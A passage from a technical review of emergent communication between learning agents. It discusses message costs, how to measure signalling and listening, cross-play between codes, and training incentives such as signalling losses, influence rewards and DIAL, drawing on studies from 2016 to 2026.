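Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, found that agents didn't learn an efficient code if such a penalty came too early. The shortest possible message is a lone end marker, which is the same for every input and so gives the listener no information. A speaker that shortens its messages before the listener can interpret them moves toward this equivalent of silence. Rita and colleagues therefore tied the penalty to accuracy, so that it stayed low while the agents explored long messages and rose once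 they were communicating well.

They also made the listener "impatient" by having it guess after every symbol and scoring all its guesses, which rewards messages that are informative early on. With both changes, the average message fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.49, counting the end marker. The shortest possible code for 1,000 inputs with their 40-symbol alphabet averages about 2.96. The agents' averages cover only successful runs, in which the listener identified more than 97 per cent of the inputs.

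A delayed cost reduced the amount of communication by four-fifths here but hardly at all in the maze. This may be because the speaker here could drop more without confusing its listener. When Rita and colleagues randomly replaced symbols in the ordinary agents' long messages, only about 11 per cent of the symbols affected the listener's answer. The impatient listener also practised on incomplete messages throughout training, so it was better prepared for short ones. In the maze, a speaker that skipped a message left its listener with no instruction for that step. Rita and colleagues had to change both the speaker and the listener to get a code as efficient as natural language, which fits this explanation.

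### Do recent studies charge from the start?

The results so far suggest that costs should begin late, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 report successful communication without describing any delay. Their agents had advantages that the pairs in the maze lacked, and some of the costs were very small.

In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used a learned gate, a part of the network that decides at each step whether to send a message. The gate corresponds to *a* in the two-state model. Four agents searched a 20-by-20 grid for targets, each seeing only a 5-by-5 area. Each message carried a penalty of 0.1, and a second, smaller penalty discouraged the agents from opening the gate. The table shows averages over eight random seeds.

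| Penalties during training | Success rate | Bits sent per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Fee of 0.1 per message | 37.1% | 1,245 |
| Penalty on opening the gate | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

Agents with the penalties succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.8 per cent for agents that couldn't communicate, so the penalties clearly didn't prevent communication. It is less certain that they improved the search, because the gain over the 35.2 per cent achieved without penalties is about as large as the variation between runs.

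The fee was large enough to matter. Each message contains four bits, so sending 800 bits takes about 200 messages and reduces the team's reward by 20. The team earns 15 for finding and extracting a target. Agents that talked as much as the unpenalised ones would have lost about 72 per episode, close to the reward for five targets.

However, these agents had help developing a code. Farooq and Iqbal also trained the part of the network that produces messages to predict the team's reward, so the messages could become informative before any agent responded to them. In the two-state model, this means D could grow while E was still zero. All the agents also used copies of the same network, and training used information that they wouldn't have when deployed. The pairs in the maze had none of these advantages, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

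The gate still has to let enough messages through. When Farooq and Iqbal made it stricter, so that the agents sent only 200 bits per episode, the success rate fell to 18.9 per cent, not far above the rate without messages.

#### Learning from the listener's mistakes

A speaker that learns only from rewards has to try a symbol and see what happens. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a method that calculates how a small change in the message would have changed the listener's result and passes this information back to the speaker. This is normally impossible with discrete symbols, because rounding a number to the nearest symbol hides the effect of small changes. To get around this, the speaker adds random noise before rounding and the listener subtracts the same noise afterwards, so the channel behaves as though it carried ordinary numbers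 with a little interference.

In their simplest test, Kapoor and colleagues had a speaker tell a listener which of six places on an 8-by-8 grid to go to. The training objective penalised the number of bits, and they mention no period without this penalty. With a negligible penalty, the agents used about 110 bits per episode. At a penalty weight of 0.0005, the agents used 90 and still succeeded every time. At 0.004, they also succeeded every time and used far fewer bits. The most common destination, which came up in 51.5 per cent of episodes, took 0.25 bits on average, while the rarest took almost 16.

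At 0.008, communication largely broke down. Kapoor and colleagues report a success rate of 55 per cent in their text, but their graph's caption describes success as perfect up to that value. If 55 per cent is right, the speaker contributed very little, because a listener that always went to the most common destination would succeed 51.5 per cent of the time.

Giving the speaker better information doesn't remove the risk that the penalty will stop communication before a code forms. The two robots faced that risk even though they knew the exact slopes of their payoffs. The collapse at 0.008 could have happened the same way. It could also have been a sensible response to the penalty, if messages about the rarer destinations no longer gained more than they lost. One way to tell would be to train a pair at 0.004 and then raise the penalty to 0.008. If that pair kept its code and still scored better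 than a pair trained at 0.008 throughout, the second pair had failed to develop a code that would have been worth using.

Kapoor and colleagues also added their method to several existing systems for larger tasks, including traffic junctions and simulated football, with five seeds each. It cut the number of bits by a factor of ten or more, and success rates often stayed the same or rose. The original systems sent 32-bit numbers, so many bits could be removed without losing information the agents needed.

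#### Costs too small to matter early

Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied efficiency penalties throughout training to five systems in which agents had to avoid collisions at a junction. Success rates rose in all five, from a range of 72–96 per cent to 95–100 per cent.

These penalties apply to messages that are highly varied or that resemble other agents' messages, whereas a fee would apply to every message sent. They are also small. Zhang and colleagues set the weights so that each penalty would be about 1 per cent of the main training loss, within fixed upper and lower limits.

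Zhang and colleagues' first version of the penalty divided the amount of information in the messages by the success rate. The penalty would therefore have been heaviest when agents rarely succeeded and most needed to experiment. For the same amount of information, it would have been 20 times as large at a success rate of 5 per cent as at 100 per cent. They replaced the division with a gentler formula, which reduces that ratio to about two, to keep the penalty from becoming excessive while success rates were low. This protected the early stage of learning, even though the penalty still applied from the start.

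In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to tell another what kind of network service a phone user needed, such as low delay for a game. During training, the agents learned which parts of a message mattered most, under a penalty for relying on too many parts and another for complexity. Both penalties were in the same objective as the task and applied from the start. When bandwidth was scarce later, the speaker dropped the least important parts. Accuracy was about 96 per cent at 250 bits per second, whereas an earlier method needed about 750 to reach its maximum of 76 per cent. The agents don't have to invent their code under the strictest limits, because those limits can apply after training.

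Communication costs can reduce sharing without causing a sudden collapse. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) trained teams under different communication costs, with 20 random seeds. Teams shared more information and achieved higher values when the cost was lower. The cost counted during learning there too. But a lower final value doesn't show whether a team shared less because the cost was too high or because it never learned to use the information.

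#### Agents that already have a language

If the difficulty lies in starting a code, message costs should do much less damage to agents that already share one. In *Communication to Completion*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated software teams of language models, which can understand each other from the first message. A chat message took 3 minutes of simulated time, an email 9 minutes plus the time to write it, and a meeting half an hour. An agent that understood its task poorly worked slowly, and a helpful message could speed it up immediately.

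On a complex project, teams that communicated without these delays spent 14.55 hours communicating, averaged over five runs, while teams that had to weigh the delays spent 7.02 hours. The teams that weighed the delays still finished every complex task, and took 24.75 hours instead of 28.

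## How can one tell which part of communication has failed?

Suppose two robots with a free lamp meet 52 per cent of their deliveries, barely more than they would by guessing. Their success rate is ½ + ½ × D × E. The speaker may be signalling perfectly (D = 1) to a listener that hardly responds (E = 0.04), or flashing almost at random (D = 0.04) to a listener that responds fully (E = 1). Both may be equally weak (D = E = 0.2). The lamp could also be at fault, since two robots with a perfect code score 52 per cent if their lamp shows the wrong colour 48 per cent of the time. These problems need different remedies, but they all produce the same score.

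The robots can also score highly without communicating. If the second robot can hear the delivery lorry, it may drive to the right door without looking at the lamp.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, propose testing signalling and listening separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or on what it does next. An agent shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. For the two robots, these conditions amount to D and E being nonzero.

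In the next table, the speaker flashes red for 90 per cent of north deliveries and 10 per cent of south ones. The listener drives north 60 per cent of the time, whatever the colour. Each entry is a share of all deliveries.

| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivery at the north door** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Delivery at the south door** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Listener drives north** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
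| **Listener drives south** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the door, out of a possible 1 bit, but none about the drive. The messages are informative but nobody uses them, and the robots succeed half the time.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on games in which both agents choose an action and a payoff table sets each agent's reward. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and each agent sent a free message before acting. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, which can't exceed about 0.69 when there are two actions.

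| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each message replaced by a random one before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message outputs never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The second row rules out communication as the explanation, because the agents signalled just as consistently when their messages never reached the partner. Their average reward in the two-action games was also almost the same, 1.42 instead of 1.43. The signals were a by-product of the network's design. An agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output reflected the action the agent was about to take.

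The partner had little to gain from the message. A separate network trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained the information.

Lowe and colleagues' formal model includes a cost for each message, but they set it to zero and left costly signalling for later work. A positive cost should make ignored messages rarer, because it gives the speaker a reason to stop sending them.

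### How to test a listener

Correlating recorded messages with the partner's actions is the obvious test of listening, but it can miss a perfect listener. Suppose a red lamp means north on even days and south on odd days, and a blue lamp means the reverse. A listener that follows the lamp without a mistake will still, over a month, drive north after about half of the red flashes and half of the blue ones.

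Switching off the channel after training is also an unreliable test of whether agents use it. Neural networks can behave erratically on inputs absent from training, so the score may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training two sets of agents from scratch, one with the channel and one without. If the channel raises the reward, the agents must be using it.

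This comparison needs care when messages are costly, because the cost also lowers the reward. With a cost of 0.10, the successful pair in the earlier worked example scored below a silent pair for the first forty updates, even though D and E rose throughout. Someone looking only at reward would have judged the channel harmful just before it became useful.

Lowe and colleagues prefer a test in which the researcher keeps the situation fixed, changes the message, and measures how far the listener's action probabilities move. For the robots, this means showing red and then blue for the same delivery, which measures E directly. Lowe and colleagues summarise the result as the causal influence of communication, which is the mutual information between message and response within each situation. In their games, this influence was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of rounds with two actions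 and 99.9 per cent of rounds with eight.

The standard version of the measure weights each message by how often the speaker sends it. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, point out that this can hide a listener's response to messages when the speaker nearly always sends the same one. If a listener always follows the lamp but the speaker flashes red 99 per cent of the time and blue the rest, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the researcher shows the listener red and blue equally often.

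Costs make this problem more likely, since a speaker that is giving up on signalling is almost always silent. When only the speaker bore a cost of 0.26, it went silent while its listener still had E = 0.52. Weighting the listener's responsiveness by the speaker's actual behaviour would give a value of zero. A researcher who flashed the lamp in the speaker's place would find that the listener was half-trained and still responded to it.

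Bouchacourt and Baroni used equal weights in a game where one agent holds a fruit, the other holds two tools, and they exchange messages until one picks a tool. Without communication, agents with no memory chose the better tool 85 per cent of the time because some tools are useful for most fruits. With communication they reached 97 per cent, and in 88 per cent of games each agent influenced the other at least once, which the reward alone wouldn't have shown.

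Replacing messages with random ones is also useful, because it tests whether agents respond to a message's content or merely to its presence. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents exchange ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate. The agents' choices depended on the numbers their partners had written. The researchers found no such dependence in single-round games when they presented random numbers in the same way. But the effect on cooperation varied unpredictably between models, so responding to a partner's numbers didn't reliably increase it.

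Agents can pass both tests and still fail completely, like the two leaders described earlier, whose codes were perfectly clear but didn't match (D = 1 and E = −1).

### Splitting the loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, measure mismatches of this kind by dividing the agents' loss in a Lewis game into two parts. In their main version, the listener assigns a probability to each state instead of acting. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

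For any speaker there is a best possible listener, which knows the speaker's habits and works out the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Even this listener has some loss if the signals are ambiguous. Rita and colleagues call that the information loss. The rest, the gap between the best listener and the actual one, is the co-adaptation loss:

total loss = H(state | signal) + average of KL(best listener ‖ actual listener).

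H is the uncertainty about the state that remains after the signal, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The formula follows from adding and subtracting the best listener's loss.

The table applies it to the two doors, in bits. The listener's response to blue mirrors its response to red.

| Speaker | Listener's probability of north after red | Total loss | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss |
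|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes at random | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always red for north, blue for south | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always red for north, blue for south | 10% | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Follows that code 90% of the time | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same loss for opposite reasons. More training would not improve the first listener, which already does as well as its speaker allows, but it would completely fix the second pair.

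With large networks, Rita and colleagues estimate the two parts by freezing the speaker and training a new "probe" listener on its messages until the probe stops improving. The probe's loss approximates the information loss, and the original listener's additional loss is the co-adaptation loss. This method takes a lot of compute because each measurement requires training a new probe.

One experiment measured information loss and co-adaptation loss in agents that had to describe objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values. The agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects and identified those almost perfectly. On new objects, the information loss still fell to nearly zero, but the co-adaptation loss rose as training went on. The speaker's messages distinguished the new objects, but the listener couldn't interpret them because it had become too specialised in the training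 set.

Restarting the listener after each of the speaker's updates, and stopping its training before it over-specialised, led to a better code. A fresh listener that learned this code from the training objects correctly identified 95 per cent of the attributes of new objects, compared with 58 per cent when the code was developed in the usual way.

#### Who gets the blame?

The split treats the two agents differently, which matters when diagnosing a failure. The pair that stopped communicating at a cost of 0.20, with D = E = 0.30, would be right 54.5 per cent of the time if made to use the lamp. The best listener for that speaker would be right 65 per cent of the time. A new listener could therefore recover 10.5 of the 45.5 points that separate the pair from a perfect score, and the other 35 would count as the speaker's ambiguity.

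But one could also freeze the listener and train a new speaker. The best speaker for that listener would reach 65 per cent too, and the listener would now appear responsible for the 35 points. Both robots had learned the same amount, and the cost had stopped them. A probe measures how much one agent could gain if the other stayed as it is. Finding out why the two never developed a better code requires changing the conditions in which they learn.

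### Three robot tasks with two bits

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, did this with simulated robots. In each of their tasks, one robot sees a hidden target with four possible values, and its partner has to act without seeing it. At every decision, 40 times a second, the first robot can send one of four symbols. Each symbol can carry 2 bits, exactly enough to identify the target.

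The tasks differ in how much the robots can learn from each other physically.

- A drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. They never touch.
- Two robot arms hold a bar and must lift it to a target that only one of them sees. Chauhan and Bera also hid the bar's position and movement from the other arm, which could otherwise have followed its partner without any message.
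- Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

The experiment compared a learned code with a hand-designed one that names the target. Both used the same four symbols, so a difference between them can't be due to the size of the channel. The experiment also tested an unrestricted channel and no channel. The table gives the average success rate over 25 random seeds.

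| Task | Unrestricted channel | Designed code | Learned code | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Two arms | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Two humanoids | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The humanoids with a learned code have a perfect score, but so do silent ones, because the handles already transmit the information a message would. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether the humanoids communicate.

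In the drone task, messages are essential and the robots learned to use them. However, the zero success rate without messages exaggerates their value, because the vehicle trained without them learned to stand still. A simple program that picks a sector and drives there succeeds 24 per cent of the time, and the learned code does about 74 percentage points better.

For the arms, the designed code raised success by 44 points over silence. The learned code raised it by 7 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 16 points either way, so it may have added nothing. Some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, which the averages don't show. In the middle half of the runs, the designed code scored 1.000, the learned code 0.482 and silence 0.368.

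The learning method explains part of this gap. Chauhan and Bera's method gives the speaker information about the listener's errors, and this had helped agents in some of the larger tasks described earlier. RIAL, an older method that learns messages from reward alone, did better with the arms, scoring 0.691, which is clearly above silence but 25 points below the designed code. Another method, ST-DRU, scored 0.486, even though both it and RIAL had slightly outperformed Chauhan and Bera's method in the drone task. Giving the agents a shared estimate of future reward during training didn't help either, and those pairs scored 0.531 over 11 seeds.

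### Represent, discover or maintain?

A learned code could fall short of a designed one in three ways. The agents may be unable to represent a good code, they may be able to represent one but never discover it, or they may discover one and then lose it as training continues.

To tell these apart, Chauhan and Bera gave the learned code a warm start by taking the robots from a finished run with the designed code and training them further with a learned one. In the first run, a fixed program had chosen the symbols, so the listener had learned to respond to messages but the speaker had never learned to send any. In the two-state model, this means E starts high and D near zero.

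The warm-started pairs reached 0.857, compared with 0.562 for pairs that started from scratch. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The designed code was still 8 points ahead, but that gap could be due to chance.

Chauhan and Bera conclude that the ordinary pairs failed to discover a code. The speaker's network could represent a useful code, because the warm start helped. Learned codes probably didn't decay either, because the warm-started pairs didn't finish with low scores even though both agents kept learning for another 15 million steps.

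They attribute the failure to the speaker's search, but their results fit a failure of joint search better. The designed-code condition is itself a test of the listener, since it pairs an untrained listener with a speaker that already has a code. Put side by side, the results for the arms are:

| Speaker at the start | Listener at the start | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the designed code | Untrained | 0.936 |
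| Untrained | Trained on the designed code | 0.857 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 0.562 |

Either agent can usually learn its part if the other already knows its own. They struggle when both have to learn at once, which is the joint exploration problem. (A later section discusses partners with fixed behaviour more generally.)

#### What else the warm start changed

The warm-started robots inherited a listener, the movement skills of both arms, and the network that estimates future reward. They also trained for twice as long in total, 30 million steps instead of 15 million. The 30-point gain combines the effects of all these advantages.

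Chauhan and Bera acknowledge this, but argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gain, because the warm start rules out the other two explanations however it works. This argument is convincing for representation but less so for maintenance. A code may survive between arms that can already carry a bar, but be lost between arms whose movements are still changing. Ordinary pairs might have begun to develop a code several times and lost it each time.

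The agents may also just have needed more training. Chauhan and Bera report that their learned channel uses a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and that a channel that seems to have failed, with a success rate of 0.38, can reach 0.98 by 13 million steps.

Two further experiments would settle much of this. The first would train ordinary pairs for 30 million steps. The second would repeat the warm start but erase the part of the listener's network that reads messages, leaving its movement skills intact. If those pairs did as badly as ordinary ones, the listener's trained ability to read messages would explain the difference. A probe listener could also show whether the speakers in failed runs sent anything informative or used one symbol for several targets, as in partial pooling.

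#### No fee for talking

The robots in these experiments earned 1 for success and smaller rewards for progress, and lost a little for each step and for dropping their load. Their messages were limited to 2 bits but carried no penalty, so the study isolates the difficulty of discovering a code. It doesn't measure how much difficulty a penalty for sending messages would add.

In the two-state model, this corresponds to robots that always send and always watch, with no fee, and they find a code from almost any starting point. The arms often didn't, so the simple model must leave out something important. It assumes that the robots know the exact slopes of their payoffs and have nothing else to learn, whereas the arms had to estimate everything from noisy rewards while also learning to lift. A fee would limit the time the arms had to find a code, and they often failed to find one even without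 that limit.

### Codes that only one partner can read

A successful pair may use a code that no other agent understands. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which a speaker from one training run works with a listener from another. In the drone task, robots succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time with their training partner. Across all 600 pairings of a drone with a vehicle from a different run, the average success rate was 14.4 per cent, which is worse than the 24 per cent a vehicle can get by picking a sector and ignoring the drone.

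These runs differed only in their random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found no sign that agents from independently written programs do worse together than agents from the same program. The average cross-play scores were 4.85 and 4.89, respectively. The study covered only one cooperative game and one training method, and that method is designed to discourage arbitrary conventions.

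Some mismatch is unavoidable, because there are 24 equally good ways to assign four symbols to four sectors. But if the codes differed only in their labels, a vehicle would interpret an unfamiliar vehicle's symbol correctly a quarter of the time on average, and translating the symbols would restore nearly perfect performance. The best translation Chauhan and Bera found between each pair of codes recovered only 17 per cent of the lost success, compared with 9 per cent for a deliberately scrambled translation.

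They also let the translation change during an episode, since a symbol might mean one thing early on and another later. This recovered slightly less, at 15 per cent. Most episodes ended quickly, so there were too few late messages to work out a translation for them.

The learned codes seem to differ in what they describe as well as in their labels. Guessing the goal's sector from the symbol was about 18 percentage points more accurate than always naming the most common sector, and guessing the direction the vehicle had to steer was about 17 points more accurate. The drones were sending a mixture of where the goal is and which way to turn, and a vehicle trained with one mixture can't read another just by swapping the symbols.

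## Which training incentives get communication started?

In Chauhan and Bera's bar-lifting task, either robot arm could usually learn its half of a code if the other arm already knew the other half. When neither agent knows a code, an engineer can still give one of them a bonus for acting as if it did. The bonus can reward the speaker for using different signals in different situations, or the listener for reacting to the signals.

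These incentives work well when messages are free, but researchers have rarely combined them with a message cost. In the two-state model, a small incentive overcomes a small cost but not a large one.

### Two extra losses

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. The first encourages positive signalling:

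signalling loss = −λ × H(signal) + average of (H(signal | observation) − target)²

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and λ is a weight. The speaker lowers this loss by using all its signals about equally often overall, but choosing them fairly predictably in any one situation.

The table applies the formula to the first robot's lamp, in bits, with λ = 1. The target is 0.5, half the maximum entropy, which is roughly what Eccles and colleagues typically used.

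| Speaker | D | H(signal) | H(signal \| door) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Red half the time at both doors | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Red for 55% of north and 45% of south deliveries | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.76 |
| Red for 89% of north and 11% of south deliveries | 0.78 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Red for north, blue for south | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The loss is lowest at D = 0.78, and it is no lower for a perfectly clear speaker than for a random one. The reward for correct drives therefore has to move D from 0.78 to its value for a perfectly clear speaker.

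Rewarding the mutual information between signal and observation would be simpler, but Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions. They suspect that it makes a speaker too rigid. To change its main signal for a situation, a speaker has to pass through a stage where two signals are equally likely, which means at least one bit of entropy. A loss that always favours certainty discourages that change. With 20 signals, a target entropy of half the maximum is about 2.2 bits, which is enough to allow the switch.

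The second loss encourages positive listening:

listening loss = −(sum over actions of |P(action | observations and messages) − P(action | observations alone)|)

The listener estimates the second probability by training a copy of its policy that receives blanks instead of messages. In the two-robot example, the loss is exactly −|E| if both colours are equally common.

Neither loss trains the agents to develop a useful code. If it rains half the time, a speaker that flashes red for 89 per cent of deliveries in the rain and 11 per cent in dry weather gets the best possible signalling loss, although its signals don't help the listener find the door. The listening loss can even do harm at first. If 80 per cent of deliveries arrive at the north door, a listener that follows a random lamp is right only half the time, while one that always chooses the north door is right 80 per cent of the time.

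Each incentive benefits the other agent. The listener's slope is D/2, so a speaker that raises D from 0.10 to 0.78 makes that slope almost eight times as steep. Likewise, a listener that reacts to colours, even wrongly, gives the speaker's choice of colour some effect on the reward. Without such incentives, training may push the agents away from communication. Eccles and colleagues point out that learners often receive a bonus for random behaviour to make them explore, and that this bonus keeps the speaker's signals close to meaningless.

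### Adding digits and hunting for treasure

Eccles and colleagues first tested the losses on a task with one message per round. The speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees a different digit and has to give the sum of the two. Without communication, the best possible success rate is 10 per cent.

In their second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see the treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it. The other can reach it, but has to search the tunnels unless its partner helps. Both score 1 each time the second agent reaches the treasure, and a new one then appears in a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps, and each agent sends one of five symbols at every step.

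The table covers 50 runs per setting. A run counts as successful if it scores above 20 per cent on the digit task or collects more than 13 treasures in Treasure Hunt, where 13 was the best score in 50 runs without a channel.

| Added losses | Digit task: successful runs | Digit task: success rate in those runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average treasures, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
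| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 92% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 99% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 94% | 15.14 |

On the digit task, the results with the signalling loss alone and with both losses differ by a single run, but the gap between either of these and no added loss is far too large to be due to chance.

To find out how the losses helped, Eccles and colleagues repeatedly paused training and calculated how much the best possible listener could earn from the current speaker's messages (the listener's potential gain) and how much the best possible speaker could earn with the current listener (the speaker's potential gain). For the two robots, these are |D|/2 and |E|/2, respectively.

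Without added losses, both gains stayed low throughout. The speaker's gain rose before the listener's with the listening loss, and after it with the signalling loss. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because there would be no reason to expect opposite orders if the losses merely made training more stable.

#### Many pairs stop at a partial code

A typical successful pair in Treasure Hunt used a very limited code. In the run with the median score among those with both losses, the first agent went to the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there. Even a perfect report of this kind carries only 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to name one of four tunnels. The other agent acted on these reports. When the researchers replaced the messages with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, it reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

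The highest-scoring pair reported on several tunnels, but less reliably. Its clearest symbol, which meant the leftmost tunnel, was right 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the median pair's clearest symbol. The losses thus got most pairs out of babbling but often left them in something like partial pooling.

#### Pushing messages apart

*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (Villanger and Bojesen, 2023) adapts the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers by penalising a speaker when two of its messages are too close together. In one of the paper's games, a guesser tries to find a three-letter sequence, and a partner who knows the sequence replies to each guess. The table gives the average score of the best batch in each of 30 runs. The highest possible average is about 1.

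| Messages | Reward alone | Signalling loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete symbols | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Real numbers | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Real numbers, with the guesser's errors passed back | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With discrete symbols, the signalling loss alone did worse than the reward alone, but adding it to the reward helped. This is what one would expect if the loss produces varied messages without regard to their use. In the last row, the loss alone did best. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that a single message could hold the whole sequence in that case, so the partner only had to keep its messages distinct, not choose what to leave out.

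### Paying the speaker for influence

An influence reward gives the speaker a bonus for changing what the listener does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as

influence = KL(listener's action probabilities after this signal ‖ its average probabilities over all signals)

and trained speakers on a weighted sum of influence and task reward. They tested it in two games where groups of agents harvest apples and can all gain by cooperating, although each is tempted not to. With five random seeds per setting, agents trained for influence earned more as a group. In one game, the best results came when the part of the network that chose messages received no task reward at all.

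Jaques and colleagues argue that a message must be informative to influence a listener, because a listener trained only on task reward will change its plans only for a message that helps it. As evidence, they report that across 100 training settings, agents that were more open to influence also earned more (the correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other). But this doesn't prove their claim, because better-trained agents might both listen more and earn more.

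Eccles and colleagues tried the same reward on the digit task, and none of the 50 runs succeeded. The reward did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt either.

Their explanation is that, for a fixed listener, the most influential way of signalling does not depend on what the speaker sees. Suppose the second robot drives north 90 per cent of the time after red and 50 per cent after blue. If the two colours are equally common, red has an influence of 0.17 bits and blue 0.13. The speaker therefore gets more reward for flashing red, whichever door the delivery is at. As red becomes more common, its influence falls, so the speaker settles on a mixture of colours. It gets no extra reward for using a different mixture for each door, so D can stay at zero.

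The argument that influence must be informative also depends on the listener having already learned which messages help. An untrained listener barely reacts to any signal, so the speaker can gain almost no influence. The phone-booth maze described earlier fits this explanation: a related reward brought the agents to the booths, but they didn't develop a code.

### Passing the listener's errors back

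*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training a speaker. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a message is one more action, and the speaker learns its value from rewards. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), the speaker sends a real number during training, so errors can pass back from the listener's network to the speaker's, as in Kapoor and colleagues' method. After training, DIAL rounds each number to 0 or 1. Noise added during training pushes the numbers towards two separate clusters, so rounding loses little information.

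Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game that amounts to matching coins. Each agent sees one coin, and the listener has to say whether the two match, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before the agents share a code, the speaker earns 0 on average after either signal, so RIAL's average correction is also 0. DIAL's correction depends on the listener's coin and action as well as on the reward, so the wins and losses no longer cancel out. This requires the listener's network to respond at least slightly to the signal, which a network with random starting weights almost always does.

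One test of RIAL and DIAL was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there. With three prisoners, every method found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch. DIAL agents with separate networks did about as well as RIAL agents that shared one, and DIAL agents with a shared network did best. In a harder game, where agents had to describe handwritten digits one bit at a time, RIAL failed and DIAL succeeded.

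DIAL assumes that one training process has access to both agents. It backpropagates gradients through the listener's network to the speaker, over a connection that carries far more information than the channel the agents will use after training. Two robots from rival manufacturers couldn't normally be trained this way. Eccles and colleagues object that the method in effect treats several agents as one. Still, many engineers can accept the assumption because they train all their agents in one simulator. Wittner's review of 29 publications, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes central training followed by separate operation as the most common arrangement.

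In terms of the two-state model, DIAL mainly removes noise, because it comes closer to supplying the slope directly. It doesn't make the slope steeper, which may partly explain why a method of this type did worse than RIAL in Chauhan and Bera's bar-lifting task.

### Messages that have to describe something

Other methods give the speaker a task it can practise without a listener. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained each agent to compress its observation into a message from which a decoder could rebuild the observation. When agents broadcast these messages, their partners learned to use them without central training. Newer papers, such as *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compare their methods with autoencoding.

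For the two robots, autoencoding would raise D towards 1 while E was still zero. It has a similar weakness to the signalling loss: if the robot's camera shows a large wall and a small delivery lorry, a two-colour lamp may end up describing the wall instead of the lorry.

*AI Mother Tongue* (2025) questions whether agents need artificial incentives at all. Its agents developed effective communication without them, using symbols from a vector-quantised autoencoder, which sorts observations into a limited set of codes. But the autoencoder ties symbols to observations before any listener responds, and so does much of what the signalling loss is meant to do. The result is therefore better evidence for grounding symbols with an autoencoder than for leaving agents to develop communication without help.

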